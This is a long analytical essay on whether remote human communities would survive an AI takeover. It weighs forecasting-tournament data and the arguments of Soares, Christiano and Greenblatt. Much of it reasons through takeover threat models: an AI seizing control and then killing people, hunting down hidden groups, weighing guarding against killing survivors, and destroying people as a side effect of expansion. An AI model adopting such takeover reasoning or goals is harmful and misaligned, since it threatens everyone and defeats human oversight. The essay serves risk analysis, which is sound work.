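Dispersal protects people best against an attacker that has to find each community separately. In a hypothetical example, 200 isolated groups are in hiding, about as many as Survival International counts today, and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the AI has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of destroying all 200 (0.95^200). With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each group, its chance of destroying them all rises to 13 per cent. It would need a success rate of about 99.65 per cent per group to have an even chance of destroying them all.

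In practice the attempts would not be independent. A new sensor that could see people through a forest canopy would make every forest group easier to find. A change to the planet's climate would affect every group at once, without the AI having to enter any refuge, so 200 groups would be hardly safer than one. The AI would still have to keep other people from noticing and stopping the work, and their ability to do that depends little on how remote the refuges are.

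A pandemic falls in between. Disease travels with people, so a village that nobody visits may be safer than a much more distant island with a weekly flight. But isolation protects a group only while it is complete, because long-isolated peoples have little resistance even to ordinary diseases. The obstacles that stopped historical armies, such as distance and lack of food, would mainly hinder an AI that had to send something into each refuge.

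### An AI that is already in control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a future AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. Its more important argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". An unsigned comment under the post suggests that the AI would have billions of years. In another comment, a reader asks why the post does not name a method that RAND missed.

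The argument about control does not depend on naming a new method. An AI that ran the world's industry would have a very large *B* and could build the machines it needed while people were still working for it. That would make RAND's fourth requirement much easier to meet.

Rotterdam is a less convincing example for remote people. The 0.01 per cent figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, and the Dutch had a commander who could surrender for the whole army, while people in refuges often had no one who could surrender for them all. Rotterdam therefore supports the claim that an AI could take over states without killing most of their citizens, but an AI trying to kill everyone would still have to search for the people who had never obeyed those states.

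Unlimited time helps the AI only if it finds people faster than they have children. Suppose 800,000 people are in hiding and the AI finds and kills 5 per cent of them each year. Without births, fewer than 5,000 would be left after about 99 years, and the last person would die after about 265. If the population would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, these times lengthen to about 161 and 432 years. At the same growth rate, an AI that found only 1 per cent a year would never finish, because the population would keep growing.

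An AI with a growing industry could probably raise that rate over the centuries, while the people in hiding could do little to have more children. The last survivors would probably be the hardest to find, as they were in Florida, where Tyler gave up on the last few hundred Seminoles because finding them cost too much. An AI might make the same decision unless it had a strong reason to finish.

### The forecasts of 2022

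The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

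The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 per cent, according to Hadshar's write-up with the institute. For 2030 the figures were 0.0001 and 0.02 per cent. Comparing the forecasts for extinction with those for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how much protection the superforecasters expected from dispersal.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
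|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI was 25 per cent of their median estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI. These shares are approximate, because they divide one median by another, a slow extinction might never count as a catastrophe, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. Still, the gap between AI and the other causes is large. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands and Amazonian tribes.

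Both groups nevertheless thought that most AI catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive. The participants worked in teams, and Hadshar quotes their written reasons. Several teams stressed how hard it would be to track down billions of people, some of them in very isolated places. Others argued that an AI would have no reason to try. One team thought that an AI seeking raw materials would be unlikely to search every jungle village for human bodies, and that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would not see the villagers as a threat. Another team expected an AI to leave remote people alone because, like the world's raccoons, they would pose little or no threat to it.

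The difficulty of tracking people down is an argument that an AI could not reach everyone, while the raccoon comparison suggests that it would not care to. RAND's study tests only the first argument, because it assumes an AI that is trying to kill everyone. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an AI might invent technologies nobody has thought of, or might kill remote people as a side effect of its industrial expansion.

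One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted groups, and called 5,000, the threshold below which the tournament counted humanity as extinct, "an incredibly small number of people". If an AI spared the uncontacted groups but disease or hunger killed more than half their members, the survivors would be too few to meet that threshold on their own. The Sahara's population could lose far more people and stay above it, but many of them live in towns with roads and telephones, and are much less isolated than the Sentinelese.

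The low threshold also means that a low extinction forecast is not very reassuring. If an AI killed everyone except 10,000 people in remote forests, that would have counted in the tournament as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The superforecasters might have given lower numbers simply because they expected powerful AI to arrive later. A survey after the tournament partly tested this by having participants assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the economy just as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the two groups must also have disagreed about what such an AI would do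 or be able to do.

For the longer period ending in 2200, the superforecasters' median estimate tripled to 3 per cent, while the experts' rose only to 7 per cent. This partly fits the Observatory's point about time, though the survey had no question about how the extinction would happen.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Again, neither group changed its view much. Existential catastrophe usually includes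 the permanent loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those from the tournament.

### What has happened since

The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Since then AI systems have also become much better at programming and at long tasks without supervision, though neither ability would let them run mines and factories without people.

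The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but this does not establish that the experts were also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions overall, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Faster progress also weakens the argument that an AI could not find remote people, but not the argument that it would have no reason to look for them.

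The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both thought that a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. This finding is much more pessimistic than the tournament's forecasts might suggest, but it concerns a far smaller disaster than extinction, so it helps little in judging whether remote people would survive.

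### Judging forecasts of something that has never happened

RAND's method works best where the answer depends on physical quantities. For example, an AI can't set off more warheads than exist, however clever it is, although it might build more. The method works less well for testing the general hypothesis that nobody can describe a way for AI to cause extinction. One convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because the next one might succeed.

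Forecasters have no past cases of AI causing human extinction to work from, and the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best answers. For questions about years after 2030, they therefore rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. The superforecasters who were best at this gave a median probability of only 0.088 per cent for extinction by 2100. This could reflect good judgement, but superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

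Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. The chance of surviving AI until then would be 99.62 per cent if the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent were correct, and 97 per cent if the experts' 3 per cent were correct. Someone who now thought the two figures equally likely to be right should, after seeing humanity survive, be only about 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters' figure.

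## Whether a capable AI would have reason to pursue remote people

The forecasters who compared remote villagers to raccoons expected an AI to ignore the villagers because they would pose little or no threat. States often left refuges alone for a similar reason. But those states also considered that their garrisons died of fever and that the villages were too poor to tax, and an AI that had taken power would face different losses and gains. AI safety researchers have debated what such an AI would do, mostly in essays and comment threads. They rely on arguments and guesses because nobody has observed one.

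### What pursuit would cost an AI

For a state, *C* was mostly the cost of paying soldiers and officials, feeding porters and replacing the men who died. An AI that ran its own machines would pay no wages and lose no men to malaria.

It would also have far more labour. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that even AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity, because they could quickly rival it in numbers and resources. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) adds that very advanced systems could copy themselves in minutes, while a government has to wait about 18 years for a new soldier.

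Although an AI could copy its software in minutes, it would need drones or robots to search a rainforest, and factories, metals, fuel and spare parts to build and run them. A battery-powered aircraft uses part of its energy to carry its battery, much as a porter eats part of the load he carries. Trees would still hide people from above, and finding each person would still take more resources as fewer remained, as it did in Florida.

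Pursuit would also take machines away from other work. In an invented example, an AI's industry doubles every year, and hunting down everyone in the world's forests and deserts would take 1 per cent of it now but only about 0.001 per cent in ten years. An AI in a hurry to grow would therefore put the search off, much as Argentina put off its advance to the Río Negro while it had other wars to fight. This gives remote people time, but it isn't a lasting reason for the AI to leave them alone.

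### What their land would yield

Remote people could offer an AI almost nothing as taxpayers, labourers or captives. If an AI had nothing else to gain from reaching them, the low return on extending control that Herbst describes would protect them better than it ever did in Africa. But the investors who paid for Argentina's southern conquest wanted land without the people on it, and an AI building an industry might want the same.

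Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, makes this case for an AI that is completely indifferent to people in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Many people reply that the sun and the asteroids contain vastly more. Soares answers that the AI could take those and the living matter too, and would burn a forest as long as it held more energy than it took to harvest. A ruler deciding whether to seize the next valley would apply the same rule, weighing what the valley would yield against the effort of taking it, however rich the rest of the kingdom was.

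By his figure, though, the forest holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the light would collect that much energy from the same ground in 50 days and then keep going, so the land would be worth more to the AI than the trees. North Sentinel has no gold or oil, but it receives roughly 12 gigawatts of sunlight on average. Panels across the whole island might produce 2.4 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors. Deserts, which few earlier states wanted, would be even better for solar power.

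An AI would presumably start with easier sites close to existing factories and power lines. Remote land would be among the last it took, and it might never take that land if its industry stopped growing early enough.

### Destruction without pursuit

A growing industry could also kill people in places it never entered. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI-risk website AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote communities, but argues that they would still suffer the side effects. The AI might cover the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants, warm it with their waste heat, block the sunlight, or take the planet apart for materials. The Yanomami suffered something similar on a small scale when miners who wanted only gold brought malaria and mercury.

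A rough calculation shows how fast waste heat could build up. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. The table shows how much the planet would have to warm to radiate away the extra heat after each doubling of energy use. The calculation leaves out greenhouse gases and other feedbacks.

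| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 5 °C |
| 11 | 40,960 | 34% | 19 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 35 °C |

Many people could survive the climate after the industry had doubled nine times, but after twelve doublings people could live outdoors in few places, if any. If the industry doubled every year, that change would take three years. The calculation applies to fusion, fission or power sent down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would take up the land.

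AISafety.info lists several ways people could escape this outcome. For example, somebody might stop the AI partway through its takeover, or the AI might care about people a little. It might also move its industry into space before the Earth got this hot, since machines need cooling too.

Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think none of this is likely to save anyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat survival as a niche scenario and write that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". The argument about side-effects is strong if the AI keeps growing on Earth and does not care about people at all, but it gives no reason to think either condition is as likely as they believe.

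### Whether survivors could be a threat

Soares also directly challenges the comparison with raccoons. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that could seriously rival the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially if they were trying to evade it.

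The argument applies poorly to most people who live in refuges today. Building an advanced AI takes specialised chips, which come from a small number of factories, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. An AI that feared a rival could seize or wreck these facilities and ignore people living in the forest. The argument is more worrying for people who fled to remote places during a takeover, since some of them might be engineers and their descendants could rebuild an industry over several centuries. AISafety.info calls remote survivors harmless only as long as they do not start rebuilding civilisation. Jamaica's government tolerated the Maroons on a somewhat similar condition.

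Replying to Soares in a comment on his post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI only slightly more capable than people might well kill most of them to be safe. But he argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggests that several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

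With stakes this large, even a remote danger could matter to the AI. Suppose sparing people means giving up a billionth of everything it could ever have, and unguarded survivors have a one in a million chance of building a rival that takes everything. The expected loss from the rival is then a thousand times what the AI gives up by sparing them. If guards lower that chance to one in a trillion, the expected loss becomes trivial. So an AI indifferent to people would have to compare what it would lose by guarding them with what it would lose by killing them.

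Guarding the Sentinelese would be easy, since India does it with a few ships and aircraft. To guard people scattered under a forest canopy, the AI would first have to find them, which is probably the hardest part of killing them too. The US government faced a similar choice with the Chiricahua who had stayed peacefully on their reservation, and deported them instead of continuing to watch them.

### Soares and Christiano on slight concern

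If sparing people sacrifices little enough, an AI that cared about them only slightly might still do it. Christiano estimates that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by more like a month than a year. A delay permanently loses some resources, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. He puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of what the AI could eventually get.

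He compares this with human generosity. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be similarly messy, with some small concern for the civilisation that made them. He could accept a chance of such concern as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

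Soares expects no such concern by default. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it share human values. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky write that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of us, which he counts as killing us.

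Soares illustrates his view with horses. Their population fell dramatically after people invented the car, and the remaining horses exist because some people like them. But Christiano could use the same example, since a mild and fairly widespread fondness was enough to keep horses from dying out. People also bred them to suit human purposes, which supports Soares's worry about what an AI would do with the humans it kept.

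Human restraint towards remote peoples gives Christiano some support. India pays to protect an island it has no use for, and Brazil recognises land for people its officials have never met. India also plans a port on Shompen land, but giving up a port would be a much larger sacrifice, as a share of a country's income, than the one Christiano has in mind, so the plan does not refute him. A greater weakness is that the comparison covers only humans, and even they rarely showed such restraint until the late twentieth century. Soares mostly points readers elsewhere for his reasons, so his post gives little basis for near-certainty that an AI wouldn't care.

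### Greenblatt's estimates

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how many people would die if AI took over. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the notes in September 2025 and calls them "pretty low-effort". He assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have already taken effectively all power. On that assumption, he expects about 50 per cent of people to die on average and gives human extinction a 25 per cent chance. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. His definition of death includes some fates that leave a person technically alive, such as having an AI rewire their brain against their will.

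He builds the 25 per cent from three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| Active hostility towards people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points, for a total of about 50 per cent.

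Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance that an AI's industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would be too weak to matter, because the AI might, for example, be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get around to something so minor. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance of avoiding this outcome. He raises that to roughly 75 per cent because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

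He does not explain why this becomes a 15 per cent chance of extinction. That step matters most for remote people, because the 10-point difference represents the cases in which expansion kills most people but leaves some alive. He may have been thinking of survivors in distant places, or of an AI that keeps a small population for its own reasons. Remoteness would help only in the first case.

Greenblatt's optimism about motives also depends heavily on trade. An AI might spare people because aliens it later met would give it something in return, or because of acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. In the comments, Greenblatt attributes roughly 60 per cent of his hope to trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own concern. He later put the chance that an AI would care enough to spare people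 without trade at about 35 per cent. If that concern were the only protection and it failed a fifth of the time, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only 28 per cent of cases instead of about 75. Anyone who finds such trades implausible would have reason to be much more pessimistic than he is.

By then he had become a little more pessimistic himself. He put the chance that rapid expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent.

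Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, very likely by less than a year, and take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. But an AI with only a slight motive to spare people might choose the way that used the fewest resources, which could mean gathering them into shelters while it boiled the oceans. To save people who had hidden from outsiders for generations, it would have to find and move them. Leaving the Earth intact would take more resources, though he thinks still less than a billionth.

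One commenter objects that a slight preference need not lead to a small allocation. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Even if preserving the Earth means giving up only one galaxy out of a billion, that galaxy may contain a hundred billion stars. An AI that liked having people around, but liked what it could do with a galaxy more, would take the galaxy.

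Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that fraction, however much the AI could do with it. He thinks most people have preferences of this kind, and that few would kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. The commenter agrees that this describes some human behaviour fairly well, as well as minds whose competing parts bargain with one another, but doubts that it describes AI systems that learn by pursuing rewards. The objection shows that an AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few resources. Greenblatt's 85 per cent therefore has to be the chance that an AI has a particular kind of motive, and nobody knows how often training produces it.

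Distance could protect people from much of the violence of a takeover, which he estimates accounts for about 5 of the 24 points of extinction risk and many of the other deaths. It would give little protection against an industry that heated the whole planet, and it would protect people from a hostile AI only as long as the AI had trouble finding them.

### While an AI's power is limited

In the early stages of a takeover, an AI might have few machines and many enemies. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a moderately superhuman AI might struggle to invent new weapons or to defeat billions of people and other AIs that wanted to stop it. *B* would then be small, and the historical argument about cost would apply fairly well. Such an AI would be concerned with armies and data centres, not with a village of foragers. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt asks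 whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30 per cent. Killing the last few thousand, in places with no electricity, would hardly improve its chances.

People in cities might be in more danger from a weak AI than from a strong one. Greenblatt and Christiano both think a weaker AI would have more reason to kill large numbers of people, because it could not be sure of winning otherwise. Remote communities would then be in more danger from the side effects of its weapons than from deliberate pursuit, since a pandemic could spread to them by accident and smoke from a nuclear war could ruin their crops.

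Competition between AIs could end this period of neglect early. Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs would gain almost nothing if they all expanded a few days faster, but one that got a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with a much larger share of the resources. An AI could then lose far more than a billionth of its resources by sparing people. Fear of rivals was also one reason European governments moved into parts of Africa they had been content to leave alone. Another commenter under Soares's post notes that the colonial powers constantly fought one another while they conquered everyone else.

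Once an AI had uncontested control, *B* would exceed *C* almost everywhere, and inaccessibility would no longer protect anyone. The fate of remote people would then depend on the AI's goals and on what else it did to the planet. Nobody knows how long an AI would take to go from limited power to full control. If industry doubled every year, remote people might have a decade or two. If machines and factories are as hard to build as Kraus suspects, they could have much longer.

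### Where the comparison with states fails

States needed people. The kings of early Southeast Asia wanted captives alive, and even governments that despised hill peoples often hired them as guides, porters or soldiers. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes similarly argues that coup leaders limit the killing because they want a population to rule. Greenblatt replies that coups are usually not very bloody even in regimes that get their income from minerals and need few citizens. But those regimes have to sell their minerals to buyers who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI with its own factories would need neither subjects nor customers, so it would have no reason to raid villages for slaves, but it would also lack one reason that states had to keep people alive.

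States also depended on the same environment as the people they left alone. No king could make the hills too hot for human life and still feed his capital. The historical explanations of why refuges survived all omit this protection, since every ruler had the same dependence. An AI that needed neither food nor air could keep working without a biosphere.

Finally, much of states' restraint came from people who could argue with the government or vote against it. Field agents persuaded Brazil to stop seeking contact with isolated groups, and voters in Ecuador chose to leave oil in the ground. Senior officers urged Jesup to let the Seminoles stay in southern Florida, but the Secretary of War refused. If many AIs shared power, some might argue for sparing people, but people themselves would have no vote or army to influence the decision.
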